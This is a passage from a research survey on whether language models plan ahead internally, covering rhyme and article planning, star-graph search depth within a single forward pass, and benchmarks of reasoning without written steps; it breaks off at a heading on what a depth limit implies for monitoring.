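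This is compatible with the results from *ParaScopes*, because a hidden state can contain the topic of the next paragraph without determining its eighth word. The probes may also have missed some information, since each had to choose among more than 128,000 tokens after training on only 1,000 passages, which contain few examples of any rare word. Still, the control shows that processing text does not by itself produce reliable information about a specific distant word. Ma and Rui do find such information in rhyming couplets, plausibly because the rhyme limits which words can fit.

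### Horizon and unused alternatives

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how far ahead a model's computation reaches without training a probe to predict the answer. Their method compresses a block of hidden states into a single code. An encoder network turns the block into a vector, which the method replaces with the nearest code in a learned list. A decoder is trained to rebuild the original hidden states from that code, which favours codes that preserve the main differences between blocks.

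They then counted how often each code a for the prompt occurred together with each code b for a later step, and calculated the mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a,b) log [p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))].

Mutual information measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the prompt and the later step each have two equally common codes. If each prompt code always occurs with its own later code, the mutual information is 1 bit. If that pairing holds 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits, and if it holds half the time, it is zero.

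Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the planning horizon by comparing a code for the prompt's hidden states with codes for the final-layer states from which the model chose each later token. They divided each result by the highest value in its experiment, so the numbers show how the relationship changes with distance but don't measure planning in absolute terms.

They trained small models on two artificial tasks. In one, the model continued strings from an invented grammar, and the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. In the other, the prompt listed the connections of a randomly generated graph in random order, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Here the mutual information did not fall steadily. On paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's code contained more information about the second node than about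 the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal. But the second node may just be easier to determine, because it must connect directly to the goal.

The planning horizon therefore depended on the task. In the grammar, nearby tokens largely determine what can come next, while in the graph, a first step is correct only if later steps can reach the goal. A model that reliably solves new graphs has probably used information about those later steps. This conclusion relies on the design of the task as well as on the mutual information, because the counting model's hidden states would also have high mutual information with distant tokens.

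The graphs also allowed a test for alternatives. Each had two correct paths and a decoy path, with no nodes in common between the correct paths and the decoy. For the graphs a model solved, the researchers compared how much information the prompt's code contained about the correct path the model had not taken and about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that it contained more about the unused correct path. Some of the models had learned to predict several future tokens at once during training:

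| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several future tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, although the difference is much smaller on long paths. The decoy was also part of the graph, so the models did more than retain what was in the prompt. Their hidden states distinguished a usable route from an unusable one, even when the models did not take the usable route.

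This result meets only half of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' definition of a branch-aware planner, because such a planner must also compare the routes. A network could retain information about both correct routes by marking every node connected to the goal, then follow whichever route it found first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, so their result, like those of Dong and colleagues and *ParaScopes*, is evidence only of what the states contain. Only the myopic training experiments show that models compute some things because they will be useful later, and the effect was small on ordinary text.

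## Planned words that shape the text before them

Information about upcoming text is part of a plan only if the model uses it. This is easiest to test where a later word constrains earlier ones, as in a rhyming couplet, whose second line has to make sense and rhyme with the first. A language model could write the second line word by word and pick a rhyming word only when it reaches the end, which researchers call improvisation. Or it could choose the last word before starting the line and write toward it.

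### A rhyme at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to be improvising.

The researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features to imitate parts of the model, then traced which features had raised the probability of "rabbit". Many of the important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

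When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, because the "rabbit" features had also been promoting features for comparisons such as "like a". In another test, they suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", trying each position in turn. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break.

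They also added "rabbit" or "green" features to a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the new line with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, the model normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The features strongly control the ending, but neither line rhymes with "light", so this is not how the model ordinarily writes.

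Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word. They chose their detailed examples from cases where the method worked, and estimate that it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot experiment on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder consists of two further copies of the model. One learns to describe a hidden state in ordinary text, and the other learns to reconstruct it from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

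The description of the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and converted both versions of the description back into hidden states. They then added the difference between the two, Δ, to the model's hidden state h at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With enough strength, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the results were awkward, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

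Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), warns that the descriptions can be wrong. The description for this couplet quoted a line about a white jacket, but the prompt contains no such line. The steering result is therefore better evidence than the description alone. The choice of prompt also weakens the replication, because Lindsey and colleagues had published the couplet in March 2025 and Opus 4.6 may have memorized its ending during training.

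The same tool also detected information about later text over a longer range. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the tool's descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote any of it. But the descriptions also suggested that the model took the user for a foreign speaker, so the tool may have detected a belief about the user more than a plan for the answer.

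### Articles chosen for their nouns

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning over a much shorter distance, in the choice of "an" before words like "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". For 105 of these, the correct next word was "an".

All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, which is easy because "a" is the more common article. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a", even when "an" was correct. Accuracy on "an" rose with size in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, but only the largest model exceeded 80%.

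A model could fail at this because it can't produce the right noun, or because it doesn't use the noun soon enough. A similar task with numbers helps separate these explanations. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should write "is" and then "1". Small models produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use the answer to choose the verb.

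Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had previously succeeded. Multiplying these features by five greatly improved performance where models had failed, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither change had much effect on "a", presumably because a model can write the default article without using information about the noun. The two mid-sized models had far fewer of these features active when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded. They seem to have the necessary connections but often fail to activate the noun's features in time.

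The "accountant" feature might raise the probability of "an" just because the two have similar vectors. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the noun's features while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker than when the other features could change, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. The influence therefore passes largely through intermediate features that represent the choice of article.

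The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen consider this unlikely because the models also plan in phrases like "there is 1 dog left", which are harder to explain as fixed units. They found a similar effect in Chinese, where the word for a unit, such as "head" in "four head of cattle", depends on the noun that follows. In ten sentences, they replaced the noun features with those from another sentence. The unit word changed to match in at most 52% of cases, and generally more often in larger models.

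But the mechanism does not work in every case. In Spanish, where the choice between "el" and "la" depends on the noun's gender, Qwen-3 models often chose the wrong article, and few features for the planned noun were active.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found planning for articles in much smaller models. They tested 23 versions of open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They did not need a transcoder. Instead, they averaged the hidden states at the end of questions that call for one noun, did the same for another noun, and used the difference for steering:

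s = 1.5 · (x̄₂ − x̄₁).

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the two averages. Adding s to the hidden state at a single position near the end of a new question made the model more likely to answer with the second noun. If this steering changed the answer from "elephant" to "whale", the model also became more likely to write "a" instead of "an". This happened in all 23 models, though steering was far from fully effective on questions that strongly suggested one answer.

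The same researchers ran a small experiment to check whether the verb determined the number that followed it. They asked Gemma-3-27B how many keys are left if there were seven and four were lost, and steered its hidden state at the question mark towards the answer "1". Its reply then used "is" in 93% of samples and gave "1" as the answer in 58%. When they instead wrote "is" into the reply and let the model continue, it never answered "1", so the steering must have changed the number in some way other than through the verb. This example worked unusually well, however, and across the test set steering produced the intended number in at most 9% of cases.

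In all these tasks, the planned word has to influence the model's output only one or two words before it appears. A couplet allows a much longer gap between the plan and the planned word.

### What a new rhyme does to the rest of the line

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines on topics from first love to the weather. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. At the end of the opening line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases.

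This is forward planning. The words in between also changed, and in the larger models they changed more than they would have from random sampling alone. But this counts as backward planning only if the new words also suit the new rhyme.

To test whether the new wording helped set up the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each version of the second line and asked the model to supply it while they steered it towards that rhyme. If the wording helped, the model should have produced the new rhyme more often after the new wording than after the original, but it did so equally often after both. Without steering, the model produced the original rhyme almost 60% of the time, even after the new wording.

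Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion by removing the opening line too. In one of their examples, a couplet's first line ends in "wing", and Gemma-2-9B continues it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "night", the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers deleted the last word from lines like this and gave the model the rest, without the opening line. If the model still tended to supply a word with the target rhyme, the earlier words in the line must have been leading to it.

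This happened more often than chance in all the models. Steered lines led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan backwards, though less strongly than larger ones.

The two tests measure different things. A phrase like "bathed in a golden" passes Maar and colleagues' test because it makes "light" likely even without the rest of the poem. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model could still see the opening line and was being steered towards the rhyme, so the wording had to make a difference beyond those cues to the ending.

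The interventions also differ. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features their search identified as rhyme sounds, and they estimate that the search missed a fair number. Maar and colleagues added the whole average difference between two groups of lines. This probably captures more of the rhyme but may also capture some meaning. Lines that end in "night" or "light" often describe darkness, and a vector that made the next line about darkness would make "light" a likely ending even without a plan to rhyme.

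Both studies found that the rhyme has much of its influence late in the line. In Qwen-3, features that respond to the approaching end of a line make the model attend back to the previous rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted these features early in the second line, most models produced the rhyme more than two words too early. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. In four couplets, setting only these two heads to their activity under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect.

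The models may still plan a few words ahead. In some couplets ending with "in the night", a feature for "night" was active in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model before it wrote the word. Hanna and Ameisen boosted similar features while the models continued children's stories, to test whether the models would build suitable phrases around the boosted word. For example, boosting "dream" sometimes produced "had a recurring dream". But even the largest model included the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding text to fit in only about 10% of its continuations.

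### Where later words find the rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku holds its candidate words at the line break, but most open models seem to take the rhyme directly from the last word of the opening line. Ma and Rui patched both positions in 14 models. This table shows, for four of the models, how often the new line took the substituted rhyme when they patched every layer at once:

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
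|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. The presence of rhyme information doesn't explain it either, since probes could detect it at the line break in the largest model of each family, on average eight tokens before the rhyme. In most of the smaller Qwen and Llama models, a probe at the line break was not reliably better than one at the first word of the new line.

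In Gemma-3-27B, patching one layer at a time shows that information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Replacing the state at the last word is effective at redirecting the rhyme in the early layers, but the effect drops sharply around layer 30. Around the same layer, replacing the state at the line break starts to matter, and at layer 33 it redirects 63% of the rhymes. With only five pairs of prompts, the 95% confidence interval is 48% to 78%.

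Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of them give at least 95% of their attention at the line break to the last word. The researchers ran the model with only the last word's hidden state changed and recorded what the five heads passed to the line break. Inserting only those outputs into a normal run redirected 57% of the rhymes, which was about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at layer 33. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

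Maar and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B still rhymed and planned well when they prevented later positions from attending to the line break. It also did well when they blocked attention to only the last word, but its performance collapsed when they blocked both. The model therefore appears to keep two usable copies of the information.

The experiments by Maar and colleagues and by Ma and Rui therefore agree more than their conclusions do. Maar and colleagues could also steer every model at the last word, and they found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2. The two groups disagree about what the last word's hidden state represents. Maar and colleagues take it to contain a plan for the next rhyme, whereas Ma and Rui treat it as part of the input that the model uses while writing.

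Steering alone can't show whether the model plans its rhyme. If the opening line ends in "brick", changing the sound stored at that word is much like changing the word itself. A model that looked back for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line would respond in the same way. Evidence of planning at this position has to come from the words between the two rhymes, which Ma and Rui did not measure.

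A separate copy of the rhyme information at the line break is more suggestive of planning, because the line break has no sound. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night" and is also active at the line break after such a word. It is inactive at the end of the second line, where the couplet is complete and no further rhyme is needed. A comparable feature in Llama-3.1-8B is not active at the line break, which is consistent with steering failing there.

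The copied information may represent a sound, though, rather than a specific word. When Maar and colleagues steered towards "light" over "night" or the reverse, they changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may develop in larger models. A plan to end with any word that rhymes with "night" gives a model less guidance for the earlier words than Haiku's plan to end with "rabbit", which could explain why the evidence of backward planning is weaker in open models.

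### Planning and improvising in one model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tried to replace hand-picked examples with a procedure that could classify any generated text, described in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into features much as transcoders do. To count as evidence of planning, a feature must promote a token that appears later in the text. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the later token, and remove the later token from the output. If a feature promotes the later token but affects the output only immediately before it, the procedure labels this improvisation.

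They first gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where sound cues combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab", so the model had improvised a good rhyme.

Nainani and colleagues' result differs from Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is universal, but Nainani and colleagues looked for a specific word on a single prompt, while Maar and colleagues measured average shifts between groups of rhymes. Nainani and colleagues' procedure can also miss a plan, because it examines only the features needed to recover about 60% of the model's original prediction.

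Nainani and colleagues then analysed 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. In one of the 13, the program has to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each, which Python numbers 1 because it counts from zero. As the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature for "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the rule.

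The result is consistent with planning, but the test is weaker than it looks. Once the model has closed the bracket, it has no reason to write "1", so the disappearance of "1" adds little evidence beyond the change in the next token. The case for planning therefore depends largely on whether the feature represents the later "1", and Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some of their features mix unrelated meanings.

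Another of their examples shows how this can go wrong. The task is to find the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The procedure traces a plan for the "2" in this formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. The model has not yet read what it has to find at that point, so the hidden state there can't contain a plan for that particular formula. Later features may still contain one.

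Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-trained model with the base model it came from. The base model solved all 11 tasks in the improvised group but only 7 of the 13 in the planned group. It still showed signs of planning, though sometimes for the wrong token. In a task to find the largest number that can be made from a list of digits, the instruction-trained model planned for "sort" and succeeded, while the base model planned for "max" and failed. Further training seems to have improved the choice of target more than it created the ability to plan.

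### Candidate words and imagined lines

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together in Haiku, and suppressing one allowed the other to shape the line. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as the model considering multiple possibilities, but it could happen without any comparison. The sound of "grab it" may activate several words that rhyme with it, and the most strongly activated word may then shape the line. Having several candidates doesn't mean the model has imagined what would lead to each of them.

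To simulate the alternatives, the model would have to represent something about the line leading to each word and choose based on how well those lines worked. The couplet experiments found possible last words at the line break but did not find drafts of the lines leading to them. The evidence fits a simpler process, in which the model selects a target early and the target influences each word it writes. A robot that stores the location of the exit and favours turns in that direction would behave similarly, without simulating a route down each corridor.

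The clearest case of competing targets is again the tetrahedral number. Nainani and colleagues found that the base model had features for both the "2" in the correct formula and a minus sign that belongs to a wrong one. The model wrote the wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1), but wrote the correct one when they suppressed the minus-sign features. Both targets could therefore influence the program, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model worked out what each would lead to before choosing one.

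Researchers could look for such a comparison by making one candidate rhyme harder to reach. A prompt could require the second line of the carrot couplet to begin with "It was a powerful", which suits "habit" much better than "rabbit". If "habit" then became the stronger candidate at the line break, the model would have taken the required opening into account before writing it. This result could also come from a learned association between "powerful" and "habit", so a convincing test would need many combinations that the model is unlikely to have seen.

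## How many steps of search fit in one forward pass

Researchers use puzzles on graphs to count a language model's steps of search, because a couplet can show only that the model prepares for a later word. A graph is a set of points (nodes) connected by lines (edges). The model must name the next node on a route without writing any reasoning first, so the whole search has to happen inside the network.

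### The star graph

In a star graph, k branches spread out from a central node called the source, and each branch is a chain of m further nodes. The prompt lists the edges in random order, then names the source and a target at the end of one branch. The model has to name the first node after the source on the path to the target.

Suppose k and m are both 3, the source is 4, the target is 5, and the edges are

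8–5, 4–6, 2–9, 0–3, 1–4, 7–2, 3–6, 9–4, 1–8.

The source's neighbours are 6, 1 and 9. Each appears in exactly two edges, so the neighbours alone don't reveal the answer, and a guess is right a third of the time. Working backwards is easiest. The only edge from 5 leads to 8, the other edge from 8 leads to 1, and 1 is next to the source, so the answer is 1. Working forwards is harder because the model has to follow all three branches until one reaches 5.

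If each branch had only two nodes, the answer would be the target's only neighbour, so a model could find the target in the list and copy the number beside it without looking ahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) therefore starts at m = 3. It counts a branch of length m as m steps, including the final step back to the source.

Less regular graphs contain easier cues. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) found that models trained to answer graph questions directly relied heavily on the number of edges pointing to each candidate answer. Star graphs lack this cue because their branches are equal.

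### Learning to copy instead of search

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, proposed the star graph as a minimal test of looking ahead. They trained models to write the whole path, which in the example is 4, 1, 8, 5. Like most language models, theirs learned by teacher forcing, which means that during training the model predicts each token from the correct previous tokens and not from its own earlier output. Training maximises

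Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁),

where p is the prompt and r is the correct path.

When the model has to predict the 8, it has been given 4 and 1, so it only needs to find the edge that leads onward from 1 and copy the number at the other end. This works for every node after the first choice, wherever the target is. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

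The shortcut can't determine the first node, because three edges lead out of the source. To choose the right one, the model has to connect the target to the source. But once it has learned to copy, training on the later nodes teaches it nothing else, and the first node is the only one it still gets wrong.

Feedback on a single node is all or nothing. A model that works out two of the three steps generally still gives a wrong answer, so it earns no more credit than one that works out none. With ten operations to choose from at each step, there would be 1,000 combinations to try for three steps and 100,000 for five. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that learning from the first node alone takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

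They trained two transformers and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right branch only about one time in k, the rate expected from guessing. They then gave the models a random neighbour of the source as the first step. In nearly every setting, the models followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

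A common criticism of next-token prediction is that errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing a mistake. A program that checks the output and backtracks could repair these mistakes, but it would not teach the model how to make the first choice.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found two changes to training that helped. The first was to have the models write the path in reverse, from target to source. Each node then had only one possible successor, and even small models learned the task. The second was to have the models predict every node from the prompt alone, without seeing the earlier nodes in the path. This was usually too hard, but the models learned it on some of the easier graphs. In the example the researchers traced, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the target.

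Other training objectives also work. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified two-layer transformer learns to trace the path backwards if it has to predict several tokens at once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model also trained to predict its own next hidden state solved close to 100% of star graphs. The failure therefore comes from the training objective, since transformers can represent the solution.

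### Mixing easy and hard graphs

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, kept the all-or-nothing answer but varied the difficulty. Their graphs have one-way edges and no loops, and the model has to name the next node on a path to a goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, which is the length of the route to the goal or of the longest competing path, whichever is shorter. (Once every competing path has come to an end, the remaining one must be right.)

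Randomly generated graphs usually have a lookahead of one or two, and a model trained on them did badly when the lookahead was five. Xu and colleagues therefore built a training set in which every lookahead from 1 to 20 was equally common and simple cues were useless. After 883 million examples, a transformer with only six layers solved new graphs almost perfectly. They describe this as performing at least 15 steps of search in one forward pass.

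To find out how the network did this, Saparov and colleagues changed its attention weights one at a time and traced which ones affected the answer. They identified a method they call path merging. The hidden state for each node stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If the set for node 1 includes node 3, and the set for node 3 includes node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to the set for node 1.

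The distance the search covers can double at each layer. On a chain of nine nodes, the first layer can connect node 1 to node 2, the second can connect it to node 3, the third to node 5 and the fourth to node 9. The network does this for all nodes in parallel. By comparison, the Sokoban network's kernels extend a route one square at a time.

Path merging explained almost all the examples the researchers analysed in trained networks, and it did not appear in an untrained one. However, the networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. That may be why a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 succeeded at 13 and 14 but not at longer ones.

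With the number of layers fixed at eight, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. In a separate test on graphs of one size, larger networks needed no fewer examples to learn. Large graphs remained difficult even when the network was trained to search one step at a time, with the earlier steps in its input.

A mathematical result shows how much depth would allow. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with L layers can look ahead

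1 + 2^(L−3)

steps for any L of at least 3, provided its hidden states are large enough for the graph. Eight layers are enough for 33 steps. The proof constructs suitable weights, but it doesn't show that training would find them.

### Training at one depth

To test what a model can discover without easier cases to build on, Xu and colleagues trained each model on star graphs with a single branch length and a single number of branches. The correct answer was only the first node, so the model had no path to copy and got no feedback on intermediate steps. If a model learned one length, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on branches one node longer.

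A model that guesses is right half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten. The researchers therefore converted accuracy into a skill score,

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. They tested 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. A model has what they call latent planning capacity at length m if it beats guessing for at least one of these numbers, at a significance level of 0.00001. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, 26 correct answers are enough. The measure therefore gives the greatest depth at which a model shows any ability, which may be well beyond the depth at which it is reliable.

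| Model | Training graphs per setting | Greatest length with above-chance results |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, instructions only | none | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, three solved examples in the prompt | none | 7 |

The smallest model started from random weights, while the Qwen models and GPT-4o were pretrained on text and then fine-tuned on the graphs. Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they prompted it with its reasoning effort set to "none". With three solved examples in the prompt, its average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, and at eight steps it did no better than guessing.

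The small transformer had perfect accuracy at three steps with up to five branches, but failed at four steps with any number of branches. Giving it 32 layers instead of eight, more attention heads or larger hidden states did not help. Larger models did better on graphs with many branches, but could search only slightly deeper. The number of nodes can't explain the depth limit, because GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes and failed on smaller ones with two branches of six.

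In most settings, the model first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which gave it chance accuracy. Then it either jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy or memorised the training graphs and never improved on new ones. Such a jump would follow from Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument about all-or-nothing feedback.

Xu and colleagues' success at three steps is compatible with the earlier report of complete failure, although they present it as contrary. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), the earlier models failed even with two paths of length five. That length includes the source, so it corresponds to m = 4, where the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* also failed. That transformer had no path to copy, so it could not use the Clever Hans cheat. Its failure suggests that missing feedback on the intermediate steps is enough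 to prevent learning.

The exact ceilings are less certain than they appear in the table. At five steps, GPT-4o succeeded with 2, 3, 5 and 10 branches but failed with 4, while Qwen 3-32B succeeded only with 4 and 5. Difficulty alone can't explain this pattern, so chance probably affects whether a training run finds the solution, and more runs might raise some ceilings. The larger models also trained on far fewer examples. The small transformer trained on 100,000 graphs, 500 times each, and GPT-4o trained on 100 graphs, ten times each. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might help GPT-4o, but consider it unlikely because the open models failed just as abruptly with larger training sets.

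### Finding a method and carrying it out

Models that had learned to solve five-step graphs could often solve longer ones without further training. Qwen 3-32B stayed above chance up to eight steps. The paper's summary also gives eight as the overall limit, although one passage implies nine for GPT-4o. But when Xu and colleagues trained models directly on graphs with six, seven or eight steps, the models never did better than chance. Models could therefore carry out searches of that length, but could not learn how from examples that long.

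The models' mistakes on longer graphs support this interpretation. For Qwen 2.5-7B, 95% of the wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch but too far from the source. The model seems to have traced the path back from the target and stopped too early.

The small transformer's attention also suggests that it works backwards. Xu and colleagues measured the share of the final token's attention to edges that went to the correct branch. If attention were spread evenly over k branches, that share would be 1/k. It was close to 1/k wherever the model failed and considerably higher where it succeeded with three or more branches. In the clearest cases, early layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes progressively closer to the source. With two branches, the share was about half even when the model succeeded, perhaps because the model could check one branch and choose the other by elimination.

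This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the chess experiments because Xu and colleagues did not cut any connections to test whether the answer depended on them.

In another experiment, the models learned to write out the backward path before answering. Every Qwen model learned this within about 20 training updates and solved graphs with 20 steps almost perfectly. The small transformer also learned it in most settings but failed on some graphs with many branches.

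The researchers then removed the written steps one at a time during training, so that the small transformer had to do more of the work internally. With two branches, it reached six steps without writing anything, twice the depth it had discovered by itself. With three or more branches, it still reached only three steps. The original limit with two branches was therefore due to the transformer not discovering the method, but with more branches its size may also have been a constraint.

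Saparov and colleagues' network probably searched much deeper because it learned a method on shallow graphs that it could extend to harder ones. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of mixing difficulties, because their network also trained on thousands of times as many different graphs, and its attention could run in both directions along the input, unlike a language model's.

Ordinary training data resembles the mixed graphs in containing both easy and hard problems. A model that learns two-step deductions from simple texts could extend them to three or four steps, so the ceilings found with single-depth training may underestimate what a language model can learn in practice. But ordinary text rarely contains hundreds of millions of examples of one search problem with every shortcut removed.

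### Newer models with reasoning switched off

These tests used a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, and stronger models have appeared since. Measurements of newer models mostly use other tasks, and some models can no longer be tested with thinking disabled. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that attempts to disable thinking in Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 returned errors.

The largest improvement is in arithmetic. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models problems with five to seven nested operations and required an immediate answer:

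| Model | Correct without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% |

The researchers wrote the opening words of the answer for the other models, but the interfaces for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 did not allow this, which may have biased those three scores. Even so, GPT-5.5's near-perfect result makes it risky to assume that unwritten reasoning improves only slowly. However, arithmetic differs from the star graph because models have probably practised it at every level of difficulty, and so had the kind of gradual training that Xu and colleagues excluded.

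Connecting facts from memory is harder for models. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%.

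In a star graph, the model repeats one operation on edges that are all in the prompt. To answer a question about Tesla, it has to recall a different fact at each step, and it can only retrieve the second fact in a later layer than the first. This may be why two steps of recall can be harder than five steps through a graph.

Earlier training experiments suggest that this ability develops slowly. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on invented facts. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models all the facts in the prompt and tested them on people's birth years. The model had to find who shared a birth year with a given person, then give that year. Even with 8 billion parameters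 and a trillion tokens of training, no model reliably did better than guessing among the three possible years.

Some failures without written reasoning have causes other than insufficient depth. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) found that with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to guessing on several simple problems as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect. One of these problems was to find which symbol is in the majority. In theory, a network can count symbols in parallel in very few layers, so the difficulty can't have come from needing a long chain of steps.

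Learning to reason in writing does not automatically improve a model's immediate answers either. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested models that make decisions in one forward pass. On 738 realistic items, versions built on a model trained to reason scored about the same as versions built on an ordinary model, with 87.4% versus 87.2% at 4 billion parameters and 90.1% for both at 9 billion. All the models made most of their errors on the items that needed reasoning.

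### What a depth limit implies for monitoring

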